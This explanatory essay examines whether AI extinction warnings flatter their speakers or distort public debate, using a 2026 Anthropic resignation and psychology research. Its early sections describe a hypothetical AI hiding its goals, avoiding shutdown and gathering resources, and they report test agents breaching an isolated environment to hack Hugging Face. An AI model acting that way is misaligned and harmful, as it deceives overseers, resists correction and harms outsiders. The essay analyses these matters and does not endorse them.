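# Do AI doom warnings serve the people who give them, and do they distort public debate?

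## What is the charge against AI doom warnings, and who makes it?

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence warn publicly that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Their critics reply that such warnings flatter the speaker, help sell the product and draw public debate away from better questions. The two sides had argued for years before a resignation in September 2026 spread the dispute beyond the AI companies to the general public and legislators.

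On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and for the last four months at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, which TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted extensively, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that senior researchers soften their words for the press but admit their fear in private. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that they had to get there first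 because nobody else would behave responsibly.

Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.) CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an AI that surpasses the most capable people. Both men qualified the claim in ways the headlines mostly left out. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.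 He feared a later system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it.

The reasoning behind the fear owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Coxon came across at school. Richard Seymour, who rejects this reasoning, sets it out in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). The argument is that a machine can become very capable without acquiring ethical aims. Training may leave it with a goal that nobody intended, and it would then have reason to hide that goal, avoid being switched off and gather resources until it no longer needed to hide. Seymour objects that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat, and that the meaning of "goal" shifts during the argument from shorthand for a regular output to a real cause of behaviour. This dispute is about whether the warning is true, and one can take either side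 whatever one thinks of Coxon's motives.

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the following evening (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*) and later passed 150 million. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026) judged that the argument was old and only the scale of the reaction was new. The reaction was partly due to other researchers joining in. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent risk was not unreasonable. The spread was also partly organised. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how Coxon decided alone to leave the industry, then took advice from friends and AI safety advocates, who quickly amplified his statements. Some of their groups have funders with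 ties to effective altruism, a philosophy of doing good that gives much weight to preventing catastrophe. Prospect suggests that the public was already uneasy about AI and that the posts may have pushed that unease past its limit, and it criticises journalists for assuming that the people who build AI must know best.

Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. But he kept shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor later asked him why, he said he liked money, and agreed that giving the shares up could win him the moral high ground.

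Events two months earlier had made all this easier to believe. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI was testing two models at the time, one of them unreleased, in an environment it had meant to isolate. According to Big Technology, an industry newsletter, hundreds of agents worked together to get through holes in the site's defences to reach a goal in the test. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. Members of the US House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The attack is good evidence that agents can harm outsiders in ways their developers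 did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that a future system could kill everyone, and Coxon himself called such events "warning shots".

Critics responded within days. On 10 September Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, said that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". The same day Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called Coxon's comments "deeply untrue" at a Goldman Sachs conference, according to an investor in the audience cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*. From the left, Natasha Lennard attacked the warnings in The Intercept on 14 September, and Seymour did so in Jacobin two days later. Serazio (2026) was still making the charge on 9 October, after the news had faded, in Fortune's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales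 pitch*.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This would include a world in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines that rule them. Marks allowed for this when he wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

In AI circles, p(doom), short for "probability of doom", means a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe. Hubinger's figure covers only the death of all humans, and only within the next ten years. These numbers express how strongly someone believes something, since there is no run of past cases to calculate them from. Big Technology calls them guesswork that a percentage makes look like mathematics. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, was ruder about AI staff who put odds on an event they have no framework for judging.

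Doom framing means presenting AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control. People can accept the risk and still dislike the framing. Marshall, for example, allows that extinction may be a very real risk but thinks it is a useless way to introduce the subject because it is so hard to picture. He would rather people ask what would happen if a rogue system took over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locked everyone out.

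Present harms are those AI is said to be causing already, such as bias, misinformation, job loss, surveillance and energy use. "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Coxon accepts the label if it means thinking "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing".

### Four claims in one charge

Critics tend to make the charge all at once, but it contains four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

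- people who give doom warnings gain standing by them;
- AI companies gain money or favourable rules;
- the warnings therefore deserve less belief;
- the warnings distort public debate.

The self-importance charge is that people warn of doom because it raises their standing, in their own eyes or in other people's. According to Jacobin's summary of Seymour's article, AI insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is "maximally important". Prospect finds the same vanity in the industry's picture of itself, in which very clever men make something so far beyond everyone else that only their genius explains the danger. Huang's remark about a "God complex" is another version of the charge. Big Technology makes a milder point, that speaking out is good for a whistleblower's career and can lead to podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Coxon's case fits the milder point well,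 since almost nobody had heard of him and within about a week he was a face of AI safety. It fits the stronger charge badly, because he walked away from shares that he could have had by waiting two months, and he says the response surprised him. Anyone can see that a speaker became famous after giving a warning, but that is poor evidence that he gave it in order to become famous.

Critics disagree about what AI companies gain from doom warnings. Seymour and Serazio say the gain is money, because a machine that could end the world sounds worth a very large investment. Seymour borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models, argues similarly in MDZ's *El discurso apocalíptico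 de la IA es una cortina de humo* that OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to impress laypeople with a superintelligence that does not exist, and so attracts investors. According to Hindustan Times, AI's boosters instead view Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win global regulations that favour the biggest companies. That would be regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage.

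Events in the first weeks gave little support to the charge that the warnings are meant to make money. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic delay its planned stock market listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Big Technology concluded that if this was marketing, it was "a massive failure", and the blogger Scott Alexander has also argued against the theory that the warnings are a sales tactic. But a few bad weeks don't show how years of such warnings have affected the companies' valuations.

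A famous man at a rich company can be right about a danger, so whether the warnings deserve less belief is a separate question. Huang comes closest to arguing outright that the speakers' motives make their warnings less credible. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him making the title's accusation against AI leaders who warn. He also says that their predictions have no grounding in science, but that is a different argument, which, if sound, would apply even to a speaker with no ulterior motive. Several critics who dislike the warnings just as much do not argue from motive. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks it a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believe. Big Technology says explicitly that a whistleblower's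 rewards do not invalidate the warning. Marshall saw mostly left-leaning critics answering by reflex that the companies were just trying to scare people, and thought that this answer suited their assumptions too well.

Distortion of debate, the last of the four, needs a standard, because otherwise critics could apply the term to any outcome they dislike. A workable standard is that debate is distorted when public beliefs, attention or policy move away from what the available evidence supports. Someone who ended September believing that Claude might kill her this year would be a clear case, since Coxon and Hubinger both denied it. Policy could be distorted if, as Jack Stilgoe of University College London fears, lawmakers build regulations around a "future fantasy" and leave the technology in use ungoverned. Gebru says that the time between a technical announcement and a Sanders bill keeps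 shrinking, and that the haste produces badly drafted laws. Distorted attention is harder to assess, because a critic would need evidence that talk of extinction caused coverage, funding or lawmaking on present harms to fall or grow more slowly.

Neither fear alone nor 150 million views meets this standard. If the chance of extinction within ten years is about one in ten, a public that thought of little else would be responding sensibly. If it is close to zero, even far less attention than September's would be too much. Dismissing the risk can also distort debate. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0 percent, a figure that misleads people if the risk is real.

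### Three groups of critics

Industry optimists build, sell or promote AI, and they think fear of it threatens something valuable. Huang, the most prominent, told CBS News that existing law on product liability and computer intrusion is enough to deal with the harms. Michael trusts the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with government to do so.

Critics of corporate power see the danger in the money and influence that a few AI companies are gathering. Gebru, Stilgoe, Lennard and Seymour all write from roughly this position. So does the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the press treats insiders, whether boosters or doomers, as the experts and labels everyone else a sceptic. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises a CNN interview in which Gebru again argued that a focus on hypothetical future machines pushes algorithmic discrimination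 and the concentration of power into the background.

The AI scientists who doubt the forecasts have a narrower complaint, that the warnings overstate the danger. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longstanding sceptic of the industry, told Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation are serious risks but that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. He wrote that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he also found Coxon's account of how OpenAI and Anthropic think "disconcerting (and plausible)". Because he largely believes Coxon, he supports the charge only in part, at most.

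The three groups agree that September's warnings gave the public an inflated picture, and the first two add that somebody profits from it, but they agree on little else. Huang expects the world to spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030 and welcomes it, while Seymour thinks the doom talk serves to justify spending on that scale. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported that Huang calls existential fears a "distraction". Lennard uses the same word, but she wants the public to look at data centres and AI weapons, whereas Huang wants no new rules at all.

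Huang has interests of his own. Demand for the chips that run AI models has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, at $5.3 trillion. CBS News asked him why Americans should trust him on safety given those incentives. He replied that Nvidia's success depends on safe products, an argument an Anthropic executive could also make about Anthropic.

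## Does warning of doom make the speaker more important?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made an early version of the self-importance charge against optimists. From the late 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec, and after him the inventor Ray Kurzweil, wrote popular books predicting that machines would overtake the human mind and that people would escape death by moving into machines. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci compared such books with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel like strangers in the present world, long for a heavenly one and expect to live there in purified bodies.

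Geraci also found that the promise brought prestige and money to those who made it. He interviewed roboticists and AI researchers for his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, and concluded that their outlook had influenced funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation and had helped make robotics and AI a priority there. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, published in Religion Dispatches, he wrote that the movement had a "cultural cachet" that set it apart from other religious visions. But Moravec and Kurzweil won this attention by promising eternal life, so anyone who applies Geraci's findings to extinction warnings has to show that predicting doom is as effective at attracting prestige and money.

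In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski turned the charge on the pessimists. He was answering Bostrom's book and the Silicon Valley investors who found it persuasive. Believers in superintelligence, he said, expect it to settle the fate of everyone who will ever live, including people simulated on computers. Bostrom had pictured the happiness of each such life as a teardrop, and thought the drops would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

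When the numbers are this large, even a tiny chance of changing the outcome outweighs anything else a person could do. If a trillion future lives are at stake and one programmer's work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the programmer saves a thousand lives on average, more than most doctors do. Ceglowski concluded that, for a believer, AI research comes before politics, malaria, hunger, war and global warming, and it is "not rational to work on any other problem".

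He thought this put a terrible burden on twenty-year-old developers and filled the industry with rich men who see themselves as superheroes. He also saw a contest for credit among the believers, in which the more outlandish someone's idea was, the more the others admired their courage in following the reasoning to the end.

Most of what Ceglowski describes would follow from believing that AI may kill everyone, whether a person's reasons for believing it are good or bad. Someone who believes this will also conclude that working on AI matters more than most jobs. The warnings of September 2026 also depend less on multiplying tiny chances by vast numbers. At Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, the risk to the eight billion people now alive is enough to make the work important, without counting any simulated people.

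The charge became common in 2023. That May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied in Undark that such talk "only elevates the status of the people closest to AI". He wrote that convincing the public that AI could end human existence is an effective way for AI scientists to show that their work is important. Calo counted some of the signatories as mentors and friends, and thought most were genuinely worried. Stephen Marche made a similar complaint in The Guardian the same year.

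Schneier on Security (2023) traced the vanity to old arguments. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had spent years fighting critics who doubted that a computer could ever match the human mind. Now that they had won, they seemed "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations had no limits. Religion News Service quotes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as saying "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." They think that some people play up the danger to win funding for their own research centres.

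In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A user of the social network Threads had asked him whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who kept working on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people at any intellectual task). LeCun saw only two explanations. One was that Amodei was intellectually dishonest or morally corrupt. The other was that he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought himself enlightened enough to have AI while "the unwashed masses" were not.

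LeCun left out the explanation that Coxon later gave for his Anthropic colleagues, that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. That thought might appeal to a vain person, or to a modest one who distrusts the competition. LeCun has since moved to a financial charge, which doesn't depend on anyone having a superiority complex. In Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), an article about Amodei's forecasts of job losses, he says that chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

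Huang used the phrase "God complex" in April 2026, mainly about jobs. The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* reports that he was complaining about forecasts like Amodei's that AI would wipe out half of the jobs for new graduates. He said such comments come from "people who are like me, CEOs", who adopt a God complex because they became CEOs, "and before you know it you know everything". He also called it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of an existential threat, according to Ma (2026), *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*. Yet he granted that the people giving these warnings are trying to be helpful, even if their predictions backfire by, for example, putting students off software engineering.

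Huang described high office as making people overconfident, which leads them to make bad forecasts. Critics often quote his phrase as though he had accused people of warning in order to feel like gods, but on his account the executives already have all the standing they could want. His explanation would also apply to confident forecasts that nothing will go wrong, such as his own estimate of a 0 percent chance that the world ends in 2030.

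Seymour's version, from September 2026, is the most generous to the speakers. He writes in Jacobin that people in technology have been saying such things for years, and cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* as reporting that Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, used to say that climate change would not kill everyone but AI could. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports his view that the more people describe AI as able to escape human control, the more powerful and indispensable its makers appear. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that the technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Neither writer assumes that anyone is lying, which makes their version more plausible. It also makes it much harder to test, because a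 sincere person with an inflated idea of his work will say the same things as one who has judged the danger correctly.

Amodei, whom LeCun accused and Huang paraphrased, has himself criticised the self-important tone of some AI talk. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he warned against grandiosity and disliked how some AI leaders and public figures on AI risk talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned against thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. An executive risks nothing by saying this, and a vain one might say it to look humble. But it does at least show that someone can take the risk seriously and find grandiose talk about it embarrassing.

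Written out as an argument, the charge needs three premises:

- warning of doom raises the speaker's standing;
- the people who give the warnings want standing;
- this wish, and not the evidence, explains why they warn.

### What a warning does for a speaker's standing

Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, tested an idea close to the claim that warnings raise the speaker's standing. They wanted to know why rumours, urban legends and witchcraft crazes contain so much about danger, and suspected that people think someone who mentions a danger is more competent than someone who does not. They wrote pairs of short product descriptions, supposedly by company employees, that gave the same information in different words except for one sentence. For a guided trek through the Amazon, one employee mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, and the other mentioned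 colourful birds and flowers. Participants read the two descriptions side by side and said which employee was more competent, or that they did not know.

Readers might be impressed by anyone who finds fault, so in the second study Boyer and Parren replaced the neutral sentence with a negative one that described no danger, such as that the Amazon is the poorest region of Brazil. In the third, they kept the negative sentences and changed the products. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought each source was more competent; the rest answered "don't know".

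| Product | Alternative to the warning | Chose the source with the warning | Chose the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon trek | neutral sentence | 73.0 | 21.6 |
| Computer program | neutral sentence | 68.5 | 26.1 |
| Stew recipe | neutral sentence | 55.9 | 40.5 |
| Amazon trek | negative sentence | 71.3 | 24.8 |
| Computer program | negative sentence | 72.9 | 24.0 |
| Stew recipe | negative sentence | 60.5 | 34.9 |
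| Washing machine | negative sentence | 66.9 | 33.1 |
| Babies' nappies | negative sentence | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| Seaside resort | negative sentence | 42.5 | 57.5 |

The warning gave no advantage for the nappies or the resort. Boyer and Parren had predicted this, because other readers in a pre-test had seen little difference in danger between the two sentences about each product. A nappy whose straps do not stick sounded nearly as bad as one that may leak and cause a rash. The advantage therefore seems to come from danger rather than from negativity alone, although in the third study the evidence for this is a comparison of one product with two others.

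Two more studies narrowed the result. In one, 69 people read the texts one after the other and rated each one's usefulness from 1 to 7. The texts people read first averaged 5.4 with a warning and 5.5 without, which is no real difference. The version with the warning scored higher only when people had already read the one without it. In the other study, 68 people also judged honesty and pleasantness. They found the source who mentioned danger more competent, less pleasant and, overall, equally honest.

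The evidence from the stew recipe is weaker than it looks. Boyer and Parren compared their percentages with one third because participants had three possible answers. Hardly anyone chose "don't know", so an even split between the two sources is a fairer comparison. By that standard, the first result for the recipe, 62 people to 45, could occur by chance roughly one time in eight. The second, 78 to 45, is still unlikely to be due to chance, as are the results for the trek and the computer program. Boyer and Parren also discarded everyone who finished too fast to have read the texts, which left 505 of the 719 people they recruited. All were US residents who did small paid jobs on an Amazon website.

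These experiments resemble the AI debate in that the supposed authors were employees describing a danger in their own company's product, as Hubinger does. They differ greatly in most other respects. The dangers were small, and readers could use the warnings at once. For example, a reader who learned not to press the control keys during installation could save a hard disk. Boyer and Parren deliberately kept to familiar products because they expected many participants to reject more outlandish claims out of hand, and much of the public finds it outlandish to claim that everyone on Earth will die.

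They guess that a graver threat would raise the speaker's apparent competence at least as much, provided people believe it, but they did not test this. They also speculate that people seldom check warnings, so someone who gave a false one can keep the reputation it earned. If they are right, forecasting extinction puts a speaker's reputation at little risk, especially when the forecast takes years to check. Nobody will be able to say until 2036 that Hubinger's decade has passed safely.

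In these experiments, people who warned of danger gained only when readers could compare them with a near-identical source who had mentioned none. Television and newspapers put Hinton next to LeCun, but the two differ in far more than whether they warn of danger, and audiences may choose between them on manner, fame or politics.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile found a similar pattern in book reviewing. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), students read excerpts from favourable and unfavourable reviews and judged the unfavourable reviewers more intelligent and expert, but less likeable. This is compatible with Boyer and Parren's claim that negativity alone does not produce their effect, because they never compared a negative sentence with a neutral one. Readers may well give some credit for fault-finding and more for pointing out a danger. However, readers can partly judge a harsh reviewer's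 skill from the review itself, whereas few can judge a forecast about superintelligence.

Coxon became famous after posting his warning. Fortune (2026) reports that he began a media tour the same day, and the country singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. But many people had said much the same before him and remained obscure, so the warning alone cannot explain his fame.

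Warnings can also lower a speaker's standing. Fortune (2025) describes Amodei's "profound anger" at being called a doomer in a podcast interview in which he also denied trying to control the AI industry. LeCun's remarks on Threads show how little respect a warning can earn from a fellow scientist. Whether a warning helps therefore depends on whose opinion matters to the speaker. Ceglowski may be right that the boldest ideas win admiration among enthusiasts, but the same ideas can make a person look ridiculous at an ordinary engineering conference. Giving warnings plausibly raises standing with some audiences, and the experiments modestly support this, but they do not establish it for warnings of extinction.

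### Do the speakers want standing?

Nearly everyone wants some status, so some of the people who warn of AI doom are bound to want it too. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to specify when that desire drives what people say in public.

*Moral Grandstanding* (2016), by the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, describes a grandstander as someone who wants others to think her morally impressive and who speaks largely to make them think so. What she says may still be true. The idea fits some parts of a doom warning better than others. When Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, he was making a moral judgement, which people can use to advertise their own virtue. Hubinger's "above 10 percent", by contrast, is a factual estimate. He may have wanted to look honest by giving it, but whether the number is right is a separate question.

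According to Tosi and Warmke, grandstanders often outbid each other, so that each speaker has to sound a little more outraged or committed than the last. If AI researchers were doing this for the public, they would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported that they instead tone down their fears for the press. This is some evidence against grandstanding towards the public, but it comes from one man with a case to make. Researchers might also exaggerate their fear in private, to colleagues who admire it.

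Joshua Grubbs and colleagues, Tosi and Warmke among them, turned the idea into a questionnaire in *Moral Grandstanding in Public Discourse* (2019). In six studies of Americans, they asked participants how much they shared moral and political views to win admiration, and how much to shame or dominate opponents. Participants who scored higher also had more status-seeking personalities and reported more moral and political conflict in their daily lives. So the motive exists, and some people have more of it than others. But a questionnaire measures only the vanity people are willing to admit, and a correlation with conflict cannot be used to identify which statements came from vanity.

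Arie Kruglanski, a social psychologist, argues in his theory of the quest for significance that people want to matter, in their own eyes and in the eyes of those they respect. Humiliation can set off this quest, and so can a chance to gain significance. What people then do depends on the stories they have learned about how to earn significance and on the company they keep. Kruglanski developed the theory mainly by studying violent extremists, but he does not think the wish to matter always leads to harm, since people also satisfy it by nursing the sick or serving their country.

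This theory could plausibly apply to AI safety, where people are told that a few clever people can save humanity, and a community honours those who try. Ceglowski's twenty-year-old developer, told that trillions of lives may depend on her, is offered more significance than most jobs provide. But the theory applies just as easily to an engineer who believes her model will cure cancer, or a critic who believes he is exposing an enormous fraud. It helps explain why people devote themselves to causes, but is much less help in predicting which cause a given person will choose.

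Research by Tosi, Warmke, Grubbs, Kruglanski, Boyer, Parren and Amabile makes it likely that some people who warn of AI catastrophe care a good deal about their standing, although none of these researchers studied such people. Their work gives no reason to think that Hinton or Coxon cares about standing more than Huang or LeCun does. Without such a comparison, the criticism that the speakers want to be important applies to almost anyone who gives interviews.

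### Why the wish does not explain the warning

Even if warnings raise the speakers' standing and the speakers want that, it doesn't follow that they warn for that reason. Surgeons gain standing by operating, and many of them enjoy it, but they usually operate because the patient is ill. To show that the wish for standing explains a warning, a critic has to show that the speaker would have kept quiet without the prospect of standing, or would have said the same thing whatever the evidence. Calo wrote that there were "almost certainly" motives beyond technical concern behind the 2023 statement. He supported this by describing how such warnings could benefit people in the industry, which establishes only an incentive.

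Geraci's work poses a problem for the critics. If Moravec and Kurzweil won prestige by promising heaven, a researcher who wants prestige has no special reason to predict extinction. Seymour's examples raise the same problem. According to Internazionale, he sees the same mechanism in the extinction warnings and in OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He objects that the company built on the work of two mathematicians and that nobody has reviewed the result. If a boast about mathematics serves the same purpose as a warning of extinction, the wish to look important can explain why people in AI make large claims, but not why one claims a breakthrough and another expects everyone to die. A critic needs something else to explain that difference, such as the speaker's temperament, friends, or reading of the evidence.

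Schneier on Security finds a motive in the old arguments, but this explanation has the same problem. LeCun has as much invested in the success of AI as Hinton and Bengio do. He helped to lay the foundations of modern deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, and won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He also had sceptics to prove wrong. If a scientist's pride in his creations led him to believe that they could destroy the world, LeCun should believe it too, but he calls Amodei "deluded about the dangers". One counterexample doesn't refute a tendency, but it considerably weakens an explanation that rests on only two pioneers.

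Sometimes the belief comes first and the sense of importance follows. A researcher may read Bostrom's argument at school, as Coxon did, find it convincing and choose her career because of it. By the time she speaks in public, she will think her work is enormously important, as anyone who accepted the argument would. An observer who meets her then cannot tell whether the belief produced the sense of importance or the reverse without evidence from earlier in her life, for example that she was looking for a grand mission before she had any view about AI.

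The wish for standing may also affect who speaks publicly without affecting what anyone believes. Suppose a hundred researchers study the same evidence and thirty conclude that the danger is serious. Most of the thirty dislike publicity and go on with their work, while the few who enjoy attention give the interviews. Viewers could reasonably conclude that the people warning about AI are self-important. They would be wrong to conclude that vanity produced the worry, since the researchers who avoid publicity share it. Critics who judge from television appearances are especially likely to make this mistake.

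These objections don't rule out a subtler version of the charge, that people can persuade themselves, without noticing, of whatever makes their work matter. Ball suggests something close to this about the industry as a whole. Samuel Marks has remarked that the more senior people at Anthropic are generally more worried. This could be self-deception, since senior people have put more of their lives into the technology, but it could equally be knowledge, since they have also seen more of it and usually know more about unreleased models.

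Geraci raises a different doubt in *Engineering Prophecies*. He writes that the likeness between predictions about robots and religious prophecy calls the predictions into question, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He adds that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike the prophets, can point to real technical progress. His argument rests on the record of such predictions, so it applies equally to a prophet with no vanity. That record is also a poor guide to extinction, because nobody would be left to count a prophecy of extinction that had come true.

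Leigh Phillips replied to Seymour's article in the same magazine a day later with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He wants the left to confront the dangers of AI without dismissing whistleblowers as "tech bros". Critics who accuse whistleblowers of self-importance seldom allow that an industry can exaggerate its powers, and its employees can enjoy the drama, even when one of them has noticed something dangerous.

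To prove that people warn of AI doom to gain status, critics would need a different kind of evidence from what is now available. Anonymous estimates of the risk would help, since they can't make anyone famous. The charge would look strong if researchers gave much lower estimates in confidence than on television. It would also look strong if they kept giving the same estimate after the evidence had plainly turned against it, or if they stopped warning as soon as it began to lose them friends, money or work.

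## Who issues these warnings, and what do they gain or lose by it?

Within three days of Coxon's resignation, at least nine current and former researchers at the large AI companies had publicly warned of catastrophe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* listed them and asked what had taken them so long. Six of the nine, including Hubinger, still worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Company leaders, academics with no company ties, advocacy group staff, and people who quit AI companies in order to speak all give such warnings. The speaker's position matters because some people can earn a salary by giving these warnings, while others may risk theirs.

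### Five kinds of speaker

Critics are most suspicious of the leaders. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 percent, according to NDTV. Several leaders held such views before they had anything to sell. Scott Alexander gives the dates on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he was already debating the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on it full time. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Alexander also cites Musk, who spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, but Musk is a weaker example because he had already invested in DeepMind.

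These dates make it hard to believe that the leaders invented the fear to promote their products. They are much weaker evidence against the charge of self-importance, because someone who thinks AI will decide humanity's future has a strong reason to want to be in charge of it, and all three men later founded AI companies.

Many of the company researchers who give warnings work on safety. Hubinger leads a safety team, and Marcus Williams, another of the nine, works on safety oversight at OpenAI. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the three laboratories. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it approached people through its own contacts, that mostly those with something to say agreed, and that safety teams are over-represented. People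 who fear AI apply for safety jobs, so these teams would contain many worried people even if the danger were slight. That explanation fits Coxon less well, because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Bengio is the best-known academic who warns of AI doom. Alexander says that Hinton, like Bengio, had no tie to a major AI company, but Hinton says he worked for Google until 2023.

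Advocacy groups employ people to reduce the danger and, often, to publicise it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. David Krueger runs Evitable, a nonprofit working on "societal-scale risks from AI", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Such groups would struggle to raise money if their donors stopped believing in the danger, so their staff have a steadier interest in alarm than an engineer with shares in Anthropic does.

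The people who quit AI companies differ in what they gave up and why they left. Kokotajlo and Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril". Leike, however, stayed in the industry by moving to Anthropic. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon deal that permitted "killer drones", so his objection was different from fear of extinction.

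People also move between these groups. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he warned that "most people could die" and announced that he was going back to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The Next Web reported that he was joining the board of its foundation, while Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he was joining its safety team. Christiano would have to be counted in both groups in any comparison of independent experts with company experts.

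### Forums, donors and fellowships

The fear first spread among people who met online. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong in 2009, and its members argued about how a machine smarter than people might behave, years before anyone could build one. Effective altruists, who had at first mostly compared charities that help the poor, took up the subject because they calculated that preventing extinction would do so much good. In 2015, researchers, enthusiasts and Musk met at a conference in Puerto Rico. Alexander writes that Musk later agreed to give the cause $10 million.

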